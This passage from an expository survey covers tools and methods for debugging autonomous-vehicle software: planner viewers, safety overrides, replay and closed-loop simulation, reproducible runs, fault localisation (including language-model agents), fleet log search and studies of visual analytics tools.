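*Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) draws a related distinction for automated planning in general. Contrastive explanations justify one past choice, while the paper's method looks only for plausible changes to the situation that would give the plan a particular property. For the vehicle at the kerb, a useful answer could be a lower chance that the pedestrian will cross, but not a street twice as wide. Re-running the planner on a single moment shows only whether that decision changes. Testing the rest of the drive requires a closed-loop simulation, in which the vehicle's new motion affects what happens next.

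### Two interfaces: Dreamview and nuBoard

Besides the fences at planned stops, Dreamview draws fences for objects that the vehicle will follow, yield to or overtake. According to Apollo, one type of stop fence marks the primary reason for stopping, and another marks an object that is also a reason to stop. A dotted line connects each yield or overtake fence to its object.

The fences show what the planner decided, and the planning and control monitor partly shows how it reached those decisions. When an engineer switches the monitor on, three groups of graphs appear beside the street scene. The planning and control graphs plot the internal states of those modules, and a latency graph shows how long each module took to publish a result after receiving its sensor data. The latency graph can therefore help an engineer trace a slow response to a delay in the system rather than a bad decision.

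Developers can also fill in a debugging message called planning_internal, which Dreamview draws as extra charts or as extra paths in the scene. A team could use this to plot cost terms and rejected candidates. These appear only if someone has written the code to record them, so an auditor who sees no alternative paths should not conclude that the planner evaluated none.

The monitor described in that manual belongs to the original Dreamview. Apollo 9.0 introduced a successor, Dreamview Plus, according to the notes for *Release 11.0*, which also cover earlier versions. Dreamview Plus has a mode for planning and control and lets developers arrange separate panels. No replacement for it appears in the notes for versions 10.0 and 11.0.

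nuBoard is the viewer for nuPlan, Motional's benchmark for planners, with about 1,300 hours of recorded human driving. It reads the results of simulations, not live data from a vehicle. nuPlan's *nuBoard* documentation lists three pages. An engineer can use the overview to find a type of scenario in which a planner scores badly, check the histograms to see whether the problem is widespread, and then open a single scenario to watch the simulated drive alongside its scores.

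These scores are not the planner's own costs. As *PC-Diffuser* (2026) explains, the benchmark gives a weight of 5 each to keeping a safe time to collision and to progress along the route, 4 to obeying the speed limit and 2 to comfort. Serious failures such as an at-fault collision then halve the total or set it to zero. A drive with 80% for progress, nothing for comfort and full marks otherwise would score:

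(5 × 1 + 5 × 0.8 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 16 ≈ 0.81

The benchmark computes the comfort score after the simulation. A low score shows that the ride was rough, but the planner may have had no comfort term. The tests also leave out perception, because nuPlan (2023) specifies that planners receive a top-down description of detected road users and obstacles. As a result, nuBoard cannot show that a real detector would have missed one of them.

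nuPlan's software is ageing, though researchers still use it. The documentation's list of changes ends with version 1.2.2 in May 2023. Ecosyste.ms' *nuplan-devkit* page, part of an index of open-source projects, gives 27 August 2025 as the date of the last code update and counts 98 open issues. The instructions for py123d, a newer toolkit for driving data, still install version 1.2, and *GRID-Planner* (2026) reported results on the benchmark in October 2026. Its researchers did not evaluate red-light violations separately because they could extract only limited data about the signals, so its scores are weak evidence about behaviour at traffic lights. Motional has meanwhile moved towards end-to-end systems. In September, Motional (2026) released a dataset called nuReasoning for training them.

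### Overrides and safety monitors

Even a complete display of costs can fail to explain what the vehicle did, because the planner doesn't make every decision by comparing costs. In Fan and colleagues' planner, traffic rules are hard constraints, while yielding, overtaking and moving aside are negotiable. Suppose the light turns red when keeping speed has a cost of 2, slowing 2.4 and stopping 7. The rule excludes the first two options, so the vehicle stops. If the viewer shows only the costs, the planner seems to have picked the worst option. The viewer should also mark the excluded options and name the rule that excluded them.

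Other software can take over from the planner. Fan and colleagues describe a safety module that triggers emergency behaviour when the modules supplying the planner stop working normally. Apollo 10.0 added a broader framework that monitors the hardware and every stage from sensor input to control. It can respond to a fault with a warning, gentle braking or emergency braking, and according to Apollo, the response starts less than a millisecond after the fault is detected. Apollo's planner can take up to 100 milliseconds to produce a trajectory, so the vehicle may already be braking hard while the screen still shows the old plan.

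An invented log shows what this looks like:

| Time (s) | Planner's trajectory | Safety monitor | Braking command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Slow at 1 m/s² | No action | 1 m/s² |
| 0.1 | Slow at 1 m/s² | Lidar data missing; emergency braking begins | 6 m/s² |
| 0.2 | Slow at 1 m/s² | Emergency braking | 6 m/s² |

Without the third column, an engineer would probably suspect that the controller had braked six times harder than planned. The log therefore needs a separate entry for each intervention, recording the component responsible, the trigger, the start and end times, the planner's original output and the command that replaced it.

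Learned planners make such records more important, because developers often combine these planners with other software. *PC-Diffuser* adds a safety filter to a neural planner and tests it on all 68 scenarios, about 7% of a standard test set, in which the planner collided without the filter. When a filter changes a trajectory, the log should hold both versions, because otherwise a good filter could hide the fact that the planner is getting worse. *SAH-Drive* (2025) describes a system designed to use a rule-based planner in ordinary situations and a learned one in unusual situations. The log for such a system has to show which planner was active, because the rule-based planner's cost table can't explain what the learned planner did.

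A human operator can also order a stop, and one version of Autoware's *Planning factors* page lists a reason for this called "emergency-operation". Without that label, someone reviewing the drive could waste time looking for an obstacle to explain the stop.

A list of reasons may also omit an influence that the software used in planning. Autoware's message format includes a reason called "adaptive-cruise", for slowing to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. According to a note in Autoware's *Planning factors* page for version 2.0, no module sends it. The module that keeps the distance publishes its behaviour as "unknown", and the default software skips anything not labelled as a stop or slowdown, so the vehicle can slow for a car in front while the list of reasons stays empty. The original message is still available on the module's own topic if the recorder stored it.

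Interventions that prevent an action are the easiest to miss because they produce no visible manoeuvre. Uber's software held back braking for one second before the fatal Tempe crash, whereas a Cruise vehicle visibly pulled over after a collision in 2023. A recorder that logs only the commands sent to the brakes would capture the pullover but not why Uber's software delayed braking, unless the software also records each command it suppresses.

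## Using replay and simulation to find the faulty module

Even a complete log, including every override and suppressed command, shows only what the software did. To find out which module caused a failure, engineers usually have to rerun part of the software with something changed.

### Tracing late braking for a cyclist

In this invented example, a vehicle is travelling at 12 m/s behind a cyclist in a cycle lane. One second into the recording, the cyclist starts to steer around a parked van and into the vehicle's lane. The vehicle does not brake until 2.6 seconds, and then it has to brake hard. An engineer starts from the brake command and works back towards the sensors:

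| Output | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Brake command | Starts at 2.6 s, as planned |
| Planned trajectory | First slows at 2.5 s |
| Prediction | First path into the vehicle's lane at 2.4 s |
| Tracking | Track 8 ends at 1.4 s; track 11 starts at 1.7 s with no sideways speed |
| Detection | No cyclist at 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 s |
| Camera and lidar | Cyclist in view throughout |

Planning and control each responded within 0.1 seconds, so neither explains the delay. The forecast was wrong until 2.4 seconds, but the track it was based on was also wrong. The earliest error was the missing detection at 1.2 seconds.

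That doesn't settle which module to repair. The tracker keeps a track through two missed frames, and the detector missed three. Either a better detector or a tracker with a longer limit might have prevented the late braking. The engineer tests the tracker first because that requires changing only one setting, and hypothesises that the vehicle would have braked about a second earlier with a limit of four frames.

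### Replay, open loop and closed loop

| Method | What runs again | The surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Nothing | As recorded |
| Open-loop re-simulation | Some or all of the driving software | As recorded, whatever the software decides |
| Closed-loop simulation | The driving software and a model of the vehicle and its surroundings | Change in response to the vehicle |

The last two differ in whether they include feedback. Shaw and colleagues define an offline test as one in which the system's behaviour at one moment has no effect on what it observes at the next.

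Replay was enough to fill in the table of outputs, but to test the hypothesis the engineer has to feed the recorded detections to the changed tracker and run prediction and planning on the result. The playback has to leave out the recorded tracks, or the prediction module would receive old and new ones together. The engineer should run the unchanged software first, because if it doesn't reproduce the late braking, an improvement in the second run is little evidence that the change helped.

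With the longer limit, the tracker keeps track 8, the forecast enters the lane at 1.5 seconds, and the plan slows the vehicle at 1.6 seconds instead of 2.5. At 12 m/s, the vehicle covers about 11 metres in those 0.9 seconds. Uber used the same kind of test after the Tempe crash, running changed software on the recorded sensor data.

The result is sound up to 1.6 seconds because the vehicle would have moved exactly as it did in the recording. After that, the recording and the new plan drift apart. If the new plan brakes 1 m/s² harder than the vehicle really did, for two seconds, the difference in position is:

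½ × 1 × 2² = 2 m

The vehicle would also be travelling 2 m/s slower. Even if its braking matched the recording from then on, it would fall another 2 metres behind every second.

| Time since the extra braking began (s) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance behind the recorded position (m) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

After two seconds, the recorded sensor data no longer match what the car would sense if it had followed the new plan. The recording shows a cyclist 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right, at an angle of 17 degrees, who should now be 12 metres ahead at 14 degrees. The van should also hide a different part of the street. The planner receives the recorded speed, which is 2 m/s too high, so it keeps commanding more braking as if its earlier commands had had no effect. This mismatch isn't apparent in a viewer, because the recorded scene still looks consistent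 with the new plan drawn on top.

In a closed-loop simulation, the vehicle follows the new commands, and the simulator generates sensor data, or a list of objects, to match the vehicle's new position. Someone also has to decide how the cyclist behaves. A cyclist who repeats the recorded path won't react to a vehicle that now stays further back. If a behaviour model steers the cyclist, the result depends on that model. *ROCAS* (2024) describes a tool that first repeats an accident in a simulator from the recorded positions, then looks for the object that triggered the accident and the software setting that was wrong.

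The choice of simulator can also affect the test result. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) shows the same lane-keeping software on the same road in three simulators. The software failed the test in two and passed in the third.

### Getting the same result twice

A re-run tests a hypothesis only if nothing else has changed, which is surprisingly hard to ensure in simulation. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues of CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. They found that a third of the driving scenarios were potentially flaky, meaning the same test could pass on one run and fail on the next. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible causes of flakiness in a mobile robot's tests, including the physics engine, rounding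 in calculations, and delays in ROS messages.

If the late braking happens in one run out of three, the unchanged software passes two-thirds of the time, so a single pass after the repair is weak evidence that it worked. If the repair changed nothing, the chance of n passes in a row is (2/3)ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at eight passes.

Part of the problem comes from ROS 2, the current version of ROS. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four modules. Module A sends messages to B and C, which both send their results to D. D first receives the result of whichever module finishes first, so the order can change from run to run. The paper also reports that earlier researchers found that a module in one version of Autoware could receive a velocity and a direction that did not match.

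Their remedy orders events by a logical time that does not depend on the computer's clock. If every connection has a logical delay of one millisecond, the results from B and C reach D at the same logical time, and a fixed rule decides which D processes first. The method can't convert some ROS 2 programs, such as those where several modules publish on the same topic.

Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026), in *RSLCPP*, run all the modules in a single process and advance the simulated clock only when every module has finished its pending work. They tested this by playing the same recorded drive to a localisation program on different processors. With ordinary ROS 2, the position error varied noticeably between runs on two processors, and on the slowest one the program lost the vehicle's position. With their method, every run on every processor gave the same result. An engineer using ordinary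 ROS 2 could therefore mistake the effect of a change of computer for the effect of a code change.

Running every computation in sequence is slow for a large system. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (2026) sets fixed times for each module to read and write data, so a simulator can run computations in parallel without changing the result.

Repeatable runs can also hide a fault. If the simulation clock waits for every module, a slow detector causes no delay in the simulation, so any late braking it causes in the real car disappears. Sagmeister and colleagues therefore let users delay each message by a chosen amount, which an engineer could take from the log.

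### Pylot and the perfect module

In 2021, Pylot, which Gog and colleagues built at the University of California, Berkeley, combined repeatable runs with realistic delays. Each module sends a message called a watermark when it has finished its output for a given timestamp. The next module waits for the watermarks from all its inputs before computing, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Pylot also measures how long the software takes to process each sensor reading and holds back the control command until the simulated clock has advanced by that amount. A slow detector therefore delays braking in the simulation as it would on the road.

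Pylot also has "perfect" modules for debugging, which take the correct answer from the simulator. An engineer who suspects the detector can replace it with a perfect one and leave the other modules unchanged. If the vehicle still brakes late, a perfect detector isn't enough to prevent the failure, and the engineer can move on to the later modules.

A successful substitution is easy to over-interpret. These would be the likely results for the cyclist:

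| Module replaced | Braking |
|---|---|
| Detector | On time |
| Tracker | On time |
| Prediction | On time |
| Control | Late |

Substituting a perfect prediction module prevents the late braking because that module has the cyclist's actual future path, which no real module could have. The original module made a reasonable forecast from a bad track. Substitution shows where a change would be enough to prevent the failure, and there may be several such places.

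In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used substitution on a larger scale. They searched for simulated collisions in which only one of Pylot's modules had made errors, then re-ran each collision with perfect output from that module. This prevented 89.2% of the collisions they had attributed to perception and 89.3% of those attributed to prediction. In the rest, later modules could make unsafe decisions even with correct input.

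For planning and control, the figure was 100%, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. There is no single correct plan to substitute, so the "perfect" planner and controller braked immediately, which would prevent many collisions regardless of which module had caused them.

To replace a module with a perfect one, engineers need its correct outputs. A simulator can supply these, but a road recording doesn't contain them. For a recorded drive, engineers can draw the boxes around objects by hand, or use the path a cyclist later took as the perfect forecast.

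### Why the first visible error may not be the cause

In the cyclist example, the first wrong output really did start the chain of events. But most logs contain errors that have nothing to do with the failure. Wang, Cheng and colleagues took 100 simulated drives that had gone well and added random errors to one module's output at a time. They ran each experiment three times, and this table shows the average share of drives that then failed:

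| Module | Small errors | Medium errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (change to boxes) | 3% (up to 10%) | 6% (up to 20%) | 19% (up to 50%) |
| Prediction (shift of path points) | 1% (up to 0.1 m) | 17% (up to 0.5 m) | 45% (up to 1 m) |
| Planning (shift of path points) | 3% (up to 0.1 m) | 15% (up to 0.2 m) | 31% (up to 0.5 m) |

An engineer who blamed the first box that was 10% too large would usually be wrong.

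Failures also tend to involve several errors at once. When Wang, Cheng and colleagues ran two existing test generators on Pylot, they could attribute only 126 of 363 collisions to a single module. Their method counts only errors in the last half-second before a collision, so it would overlook a track lost more than a second earlier.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, sort abnormal outputs into four types. For the cyclist, they might look like this:

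- **Source fault:** the detector misses the cyclist for three frames.
- **Propagated effect:** the forecast keeps the cyclist in the cycle lane.
- **Compensatory response:** the vehicle brakes hard at 2.6 seconds.
- **Incidental anomaly:** a parked car across the street flickers between "car" and "unknown".

The hard braking is the easiest to see on a plot, but it's also the part that prevented a crash.

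A real bug in Apollo shows that a prediction fault can look like a planning fault. A vehicle stayed behind a nearly stationary car although it had room to overtake, because the prediction module had wrongly forecast that the car would get in the way. The module had a filter to discard predicted lane changes by cars close to the ego vehicle, but the filter did not check whether a predicted path was a lane change. It also discarded paths in which a car stayed in its lane, so the module fell back on a wrong one. The repair added the missing check.

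Modules can also interact in ways that no single output reveals. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless mining truck that stopped at a ramp edge representing a forbidden drop-off, but drove onto the edge on some repeat runs. The software searched for undriveable ground only below a certain speed. When the truck briefly exceeded its speed limit, the search switched off and the edge disappeared from the truck's picture of the ground. The person who reported the problem had noticed the speeding and blamed the speed control. The developers fixed the switch so that a small change in speed would no longer turn the search on or off.

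A module's output can be correct but arrive too late. A viewer that places each box at its capture time won't show this delay. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists several tools that measure the delay from sensor to command in stacks such as Autoware. One of them, TILDE, also tracks the age of the data behind each message and reports missed deadlines while the software runs.

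### Checking the fix on other cases

The longer tracking limit worked for one cyclist, but elsewhere it could keep boxes for objects that have really gone. The engineer therefore needs recordings of both situations. The results might look like this:

| Recordings | Limit of two frames | Limit of four frames |
|---|---|---|
| 40 in which the detector briefly lost a road user | 9 late responses | 2 late responses |
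| 200 in which an object really left the scene | 1 unnecessary braking | 7 unnecessary brakings |

Open-loop re-simulation is enough for this check because the engineer needs only the first response in each recording. Given these numbers, retraining the detector may be the better repair, even though changing the tracker setting fixed the original case. Whichever repair the team chooses, it should keep the cyclist recording in its test collection so that it notices if a later change brings the fault back.

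### A small research field

Researchers have written far more about finding failures in self-driving software than about tracing their causes. For a mapping study published in January 2026, Shaw and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an index of more than 250 million scholarly works, for papers from January 2015 to February 2025. They got 6,641 results and screened the 2,000 that OpenAlex ranked as most relevant. To check this cut-off, they confirmed that ten relevant papers they already knew were all in the top 1,300. Two reviewers independently screened the papers by title, then abstract, then full text, and found that only 15 met the criteria.

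Two of the 15 papers list bugs and repairs. Of the other 13, ten try to locate a fault, four simplify the failing scenario, three explain a failure and three repair one; some do more than one of these. The most common technique, used in five papers, is to check causal links or test whether the software breaks stated rules.

Engineers can simplify a scenario by removing road users one at a time for as long as the failure persists. This saves time in later re-runs, but removing one vehicle can change what the others do. For example, a cyclist who pulled out to pass a parked van would have no reason to do so if the van were removed.

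Shaw and colleagues list only ten tools. Five are simulation environments, including LGSVL, which Wang, Cheng and colleagues had to replace because it closed in 2022. Others, such as Matlab, are general-purpose software. Most of the papers describe a method without publishing the code.

The study leaves out end-to-end models. Shaw and colleagues argue that debugging them is largely general neural-network analysis, and that many existing techniques need access to separate modules. The study includes only 15 papers from ten years, which is very few for software that already carries passengers, even though excluding these models and strictly separating testing from debugging both lowered the total.

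### Automated fault localisation

One of the 15, *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024), describes a tool that uses simulation to test what would have happened if a module's output had been different. The tool identified the right module and message for every real bug in its test set. Shaw and colleagues noted that no tool could yet pinpoint the responsible lines of code. Two experiments from 2026 get closer, using language models that work from recordings without re-running the drive.

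HINT, a system by Zheng and colleagues, first picks a module, then compares what the design documents require with what the code does. They tested it on Apollo with 63 inserted faults and nine real bugs, and it identified the correct module for eight of the real bugs. The next table shows how often the faulty class, a unit of code that groups related functions, was among the first five suggestions. Claude Code is a general coding agent from Anthropic.

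| System | Inserted faults | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| HINT | 66.7% | 77.8% |
| Claude Code with HINT's diagnostic scripts | 55.6% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code alone | 28.6% | 55.6% |

HINT and Claude Code alone differed by only two cases on the real bugs. The test also included no perception faults, and every failure appeared within five seconds of its trigger.

HINT draws a top-down view of the traffic and writes a description of the scene before it looks for the cause of a failure. When Zheng and colleagues removed this step and left only numbers and rule violations, HINT identified the faulty module for three of the nine real bugs, down from eight. This suggests that a reconstructed scene helps a language model diagnose failures, though it is little evidence that the same holds for human engineers.

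Seegers and colleagues worked with 12 real incidents from Volvo's driverless trucks. Several AI agents examined each recording with different methods, and only one was given the cause suspected by the person who reported the problem. The agents' top three explanations included the faulty file in 10 of the 12 cases, compared with 8 for a single agent using the same model. In the ramp case, all three of the single agent's explanations followed the reporter's mistaken theory. The median cost per incident was $8.69 for the multiple agents and $0.94 for the single agent.

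Two Volvo engineers who knew the actual repairs judged the agents' explanations. One accepted at least one of the top three in nine cases, the other in only four. In three cases, the agents named a file or module that the repair had changed, but neither engineer accepted the explanation of the fault.

The engineers agreed more about the timeline of events that the system builds from each recording. Both said it at least narrowed the search to the right area in 8 of the 12 cases, including two in which neither accepted any explanation. However, the system builds the timeline from unusual values and events, so it may not show that a message never arrived.

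Neither system tests its own explanations by running the software again. Seegers and colleagues suggest doing this next, using simulations built from the timeline and each proposed cause. Until then, an engineer has to make the change, re-run the drive and see whether the vehicle brakes in time.

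## Searching many drives, and whether visual tools help

Before anyone can trace a fault, someone has to pick out a recording to examine, which is difficult in a large fleet. A fleet of 100 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would add 1,000 hours of recordings daily. One vehicle with a full set of cameras and lidar produces about 4 terabytes an hour, according to the *RefAV* project, which tests ways of searching driving logs. Nobody can watch all of it, so teams search stored recordings and use triggers, which flag moments during a drive or soon after it.

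### Common triggers and searches

| Method | What it finds | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator tag | Moments when a person in the vehicle pressed a button | People press late, and driverless vehicles carry no operator |
| Disengagement | Moments when a human took over or the software handed back control | Many takeovers are only precautions |
| Hard braking or steering | Sudden movements of the vehicle | Misses cases in which the vehicle should have reacted but didn't |
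| Disagreement between software versions | Moments when new software, run on an old recording, plans something different | Both versions may make the same mistake |
| Rule violation | Events such as crossing a stop line on red | Often relies on the software's own reading of the light |
| Similarity search | Clips that resemble an example | May match the scenery and not the movement |
| Plain-language query | Clips that fit a description, such as "cyclist passes a parked van" | May interpret the description wrongly |

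A clip has to begin well before the trigger. In the earlier example of late braking for a cyclist, the detector lost the cyclist 1.4 seconds before the vehicle braked, so a clip that started with the braking would leave out the cause.

Some companies label recordings in advance. *SMc2f* (Chen and Greer, 2026) describes a system at Motional that stores tags for basic relations between road users in a database that engineers can query. This works well for events that someone anticipated, but for a new kind of event, the team has to define a new tag and compute it for the old recordings.

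Similarity search avoids fixed tags. A neural network turns each clip into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the search ranks clips by how close their embeddings are to the query's. The query can be a clip or a sentence. Chen, Jacobson and colleagues (2026), in *TraVEL*, found that a general-purpose network gave too much weight to scenery. Two daytime clips had a similarity of 0.420, although one vehicle sped up through a left turn and the other slowed through a right turn. The same left turn by day and by night scored only 0.123. After the researchers trained the network to group clips by the vehicle's movement, the score for the two different turns fell to 0.094 and the score for the matching turns rose to 0.462.

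The test of the search used 1,715 eight-second clips. Before training, a description's own clip appeared in the first ten results for 7.8% of queries, and after training for 39.8%. This measure is strict, because other clips may fit the description just as well. Results varied with the type of movement. Average precision, which is high when matching clips come near the top of the list, was 89.4% for staying stopped, about 20% for lane changes to the right and 6.8% for drifting slightly right within a lane, so the search would give little help to an engineer looking for small, unexplained swerves.

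### From a sentence to a search program

The simplest way to search drives in plain language is to turn the video into text first. In *OctoSense* (2026), a model writes a caption for every five seconds of images, also using a sentence about the vehicle's speed, turning and distance travelled. The search then compares the embedding of the query with those of the captions. It can't find details that the captions leave out.

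Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2025), in *RefAV*, search the tracks of road users instead:

1. Perception software processes the recording offline and tracks every object it finds.
2. A language model receives the query and a list of small functions, such as "turning" or "in front of".
3. The model combines these functions into a program.
4. The program runs on the tracks and returns the matching objects and times.

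Given the query "ego vehicle following vehicle being crossed by a jaywalking pedestrian", the program looks for a vehicle ahead whose path a pedestrian crosses, and excludes pedestrians on a marked crossing.

The benchmark has 10,000 descriptions and 1,000 recordings of 15 to 20 seconds. Its main score, HOTA-Temporal, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a search returns the right objects in the right places at the right times. Returning every object for every query scores 13.3, even with perfect tracks. The program method scored 50.1. In the later conference version, *RefAV* (2026), the language model GPT-5 scored 37.2 when it received the tracks and map without the ready-made functions.

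The program method reached 64.8 when it used human-labelled tracks instead of the software's own. Better perception would therefore help, but many errors come from the programs. For example, the original functions could not express weather or lighting. Language models also confuse "bicycles in front of the car" with "car in front of the bicycles", which can produce convincing but wrong clips. Even 64.8 may overstate how well the method works, because Davidson and colleagues generated many of the descriptions from the same functions that the search uses.

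For the 2026 contest, the organisers increased the number of visual events from 120 to 600 and gave every description both matching and non-matching examples. The standard program method scored 26.3 on the new test. Because the test changed, the best 2026 score of 38.5 is not directly comparable with the 53.4 that won in 2025.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, came third on the main score and first at identifying the right moments. They measured the effect of each addition on a separate set of recordings:

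| Version of the search | HOTA-Temporal | Balanced accuracy by moment |
|---|---|---|
| Basic program | 22.1 | 67.2% |
| With repaired tracks | 24.0 | 67.5% |
| With better functions | 31.5 | 74.6% |
| With programs corrected after trial runs | 34.0 | 76.0% |
| With reworded queries | 35.0 | 77.9% |

Repairing the tracks meant rejoining broken ones and removing false boxes. The better functions gave the largest gain. They assessed movement over several frames instead of one, and used a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, to check things that tracks don't record, such as traffic-light colours. In the trial runs, the system summarised what each program returned from real logs so the language model could correct programs that found nothing or picked the wrong type of object. The rewording step had strict limits and could not, for instance, turn "passing" into "overtaking".

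Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the matching cases that the search finds and the non-matching cases that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. The highest figure for whole recordings in the 2026 contest was about 81%, which sounds useful until the events are rare. Suppose a search gets 80% of both groups right, and 100 of a fleet's 100,000 clips show the event:

matches found = 0.8 × 100 = 80

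false results = 0.2 × 99,900 = 19,980

Only about one result in 250 would be correct, so a search of a large fleet has to rank its results.

In *Driving Video Retrieval for Complex Queries with Structured Grounding*, Yao, Garg and colleagues (2026) rank clips by combining rules, embeddings and keywords. A language model can write a plausible rule for a vehicle cutting in, but it has no information about the distances the perception software typically reports in such cases. The researchers therefore tuned the rules' thresholds on 1,147 dashcam videos, then ran 41 queries on 583 others. At least one correct clip appeared in the first ten results for 73.2% of queries, compared with 65.9% without tuning and 68.3% for the best search that used embeddings alone. Those gaps amount to only three queries and two. The advantage was larger for the first result, which was correct for 11 queries instead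 of 6.

### The selection problem

A search based on the vehicle's own detections cannot find an object that the vehicle never detected. Suppose pedestrians cross in front of a fleet's vehicles 1,000 times and the software misses the pedestrian completely in 20 cases. A search for crossing pedestrians can return at most the other 980. An engineer who opens all 980 will find a track for the pedestrian in each and may conclude that the detector never misses a crossing pedestrian, although it misses 2% of them.

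Other triggers share this weakness. If the vehicle doesn't detect the pedestrian, it probably won't brake hard for her. A minimum-distance rule needs a track to measure from, and a comparison between software versions helps only if one of them detects her.

Yao and colleagues tested a milder form of the problem by damaging the perception data for their search. Removing half of the detections at random lowered the success rate for the first ten results from 73.2% to 70.2%. Long runs of missed detections lowered it to 62.6%, below the rate for searching by embeddings alone. The second test affected a larger share of the data, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of long gaps. But real detectors tend to miss the same object repeatedly, since whatever hides it in one frame usually hides it in the next.

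A search that uses camera images can still miss pedestrians who have no track. Chen and Greer first pick out the periods in which the images fit the query, then search only the tracks from those periods. This saves computation, but the second step still misses those pedestrians. An engineer could look for them in the periods that pass the image search but contain no matching track. Deng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge*, instead use images at the end to discard false results, so this check cannot add events that the track search missed.

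The trigger in *nuReasoning* (2026) works directly from images, using a vision-language model to score 30-second front-camera clips from 1 to 10 for rarity and danger. However, the model is instructed to count an unusual element as valuable only if it clearly changes the vehicle's behaviour. A clip of a vehicle driving past a pedestrian without reacting would fail that condition, even though the missing reaction is the fault.

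### Finding what the software missed

**Offline re-labelling** runs a larger model on the recording after the drive. This model doesn't have to run in real time, and it can use later frames. If the pedestrian is hard to recognise at 60 metres but obvious at 20, the model can track her backwards through the recording. Any object it finds that the vehicle didn't is a possible missed detection. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that these models also make mistakes, and that human review is slow because the mistakes are unpredictable.

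Human labels are not complete either. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) re-examined 600 images from KITTI, a well-known driving dataset, and found that the original labels left out 41.5% of the objects. The researchers' corrected labels still left out 11.6%. If a pedestrian is missing from both the vehicle's output and the reference labels, comparing the two shows no error.

Another approach is to train a second network to recognise when the detector is likely to have failed. *LFA* (2026) trains such a network on the detector's internal values. The examples of failure are frames in which the detector missed at least one labelled object. The network could flag a frame without locating the missing object. Because it learns from labels, gaps in the labels can lead to gaps in what it flags.

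A passenger, a cyclist or a remote assistant may report a near miss that the vehicle's software did not register. Most people never file a report, though, and those who do may give only an approximate time. Data from other sensors can help narrow down the time. An accelerometer may register contact with an object, lidar points may appear in the vehicle's path where no track exists, and a roadside camera may show someone the vehicle could not see behind a parked van.

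A team also needs a random sample of clips, because none of these methods shows how many cases it missed. If reviewers watch 3,000 random clips and find no missed pedestrian, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 1,000 clips contain a miss that they would have noticed. Watching the sample takes almost 17 hours at 20 seconds a clip.

### From scores to scenes

Visual analytics systems such as nuBoard combine calculated scores with interactive displays, so an engineer can move from a summary to the relevant moment in a drive.

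*Visual Evaluation for Autonomous Driving* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2021), presented at the IEEE VIS conference, describes an early system for complete driving stacks. Engineers often had a single score for a whole system and could not tell which module had lowered it. For example, five modules that score 90, 90, 90, 90 and 40 have the same average as five that each score 80.

The researchers worked with specialists in driving algorithms and used data from simulated drives, including perception results, forecasts, planned routes, control values and measures of comfort. Their system has five linked views:

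- An animated scene shows the simulated drive.
- A radar chart gives each of the five modules its own axis, next to an overall score.
- A timeline shows how the scores change.
- A parallel-coordinates plot gives each contributing factor a vertical axis and lets the user change its priority.
- Further charts show speed, acceleration, steering angle and the types and priorities of obstacles.

An engineer might notice a dip on the timeline, use the radar chart to see which module scored badly, look up the responsible factor and then watch that moment in the scene. Because users can change the priorities, two engineers can get different overall scores from the same drive, so they need to record their settings.

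Hou and colleagues report that experts could identify problems in each component and that their feedback confirmed the system's usefulness. These experts were involved in the project, and the abstract does not give their number. Their feedback supports the claim that specialists found the views useful, but it doesn't measure whether they found faults faster.

*Geo-Context Aware Study of Vision-Based Autonomous Driving Models and Spatial Video Data* (2021) describes a web interface for studying how driving models behave in different surroundings. Five experts tried it, two in engineering and three in urban studies and related fields. Each explored New York City data in a session of one to two hours, which included a demonstration and an interview.

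In *Interpreting Autonomous Driving Corner Cases*, Sun, Shao and colleagues later criticised Hou and colleagues' system because it scored modules without showing how they worked inside. Their own system starts with plots that reveal moments of hard braking and sharp steering, then lets the user inspect each module at those moments. For example, the user can compare successive forecasts of an object's path with the path it took. Three specialists from an electric-car company advised on the design for about a year.

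The researchers demonstrated it on two events from a single simulated Apollo drive. In one, the vehicle braked at a junction after the software forecast that another road user would turn left. That road user instead stopped before the junction, and the researchers concluded that the prediction module had handled the situation badly.

### Do viewers make engineers faster or more accurate?

To test whether a viewer helps, researchers would give two groups of comparable engineers the same faults, one group using the viewer and the other its usual tools, and measure how quickly and accurately each group diagnosed them. Such controlled evidence is scarce for engineering viewers. *Complex Cognition* (2026) explains that evaluating visual analytics by experiment is relatively easy for one chart and a simple task, but very difficult for a whole system and a complex task. It suggests testing a system's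 core tools separately as a compromise.

The studies covered so far provide different kinds of evidence:

| Study | Participants | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Padilla and colleagues, hurricane forecasts | 182 students | Controlled comparison of displays |
| Jose and colleagues, ship manoeuvres | 4 officers | Trial in simulated encounters, with feedback |
| *Geo-Context Aware Study* | 5 experts | Test use and interviews |
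| Hou and colleagues | Experts involved in the project | Simulated cases and feedback |
| Sun and colleagues | Experts at a workshop, number not stated | Two case studies and a questionnaire |

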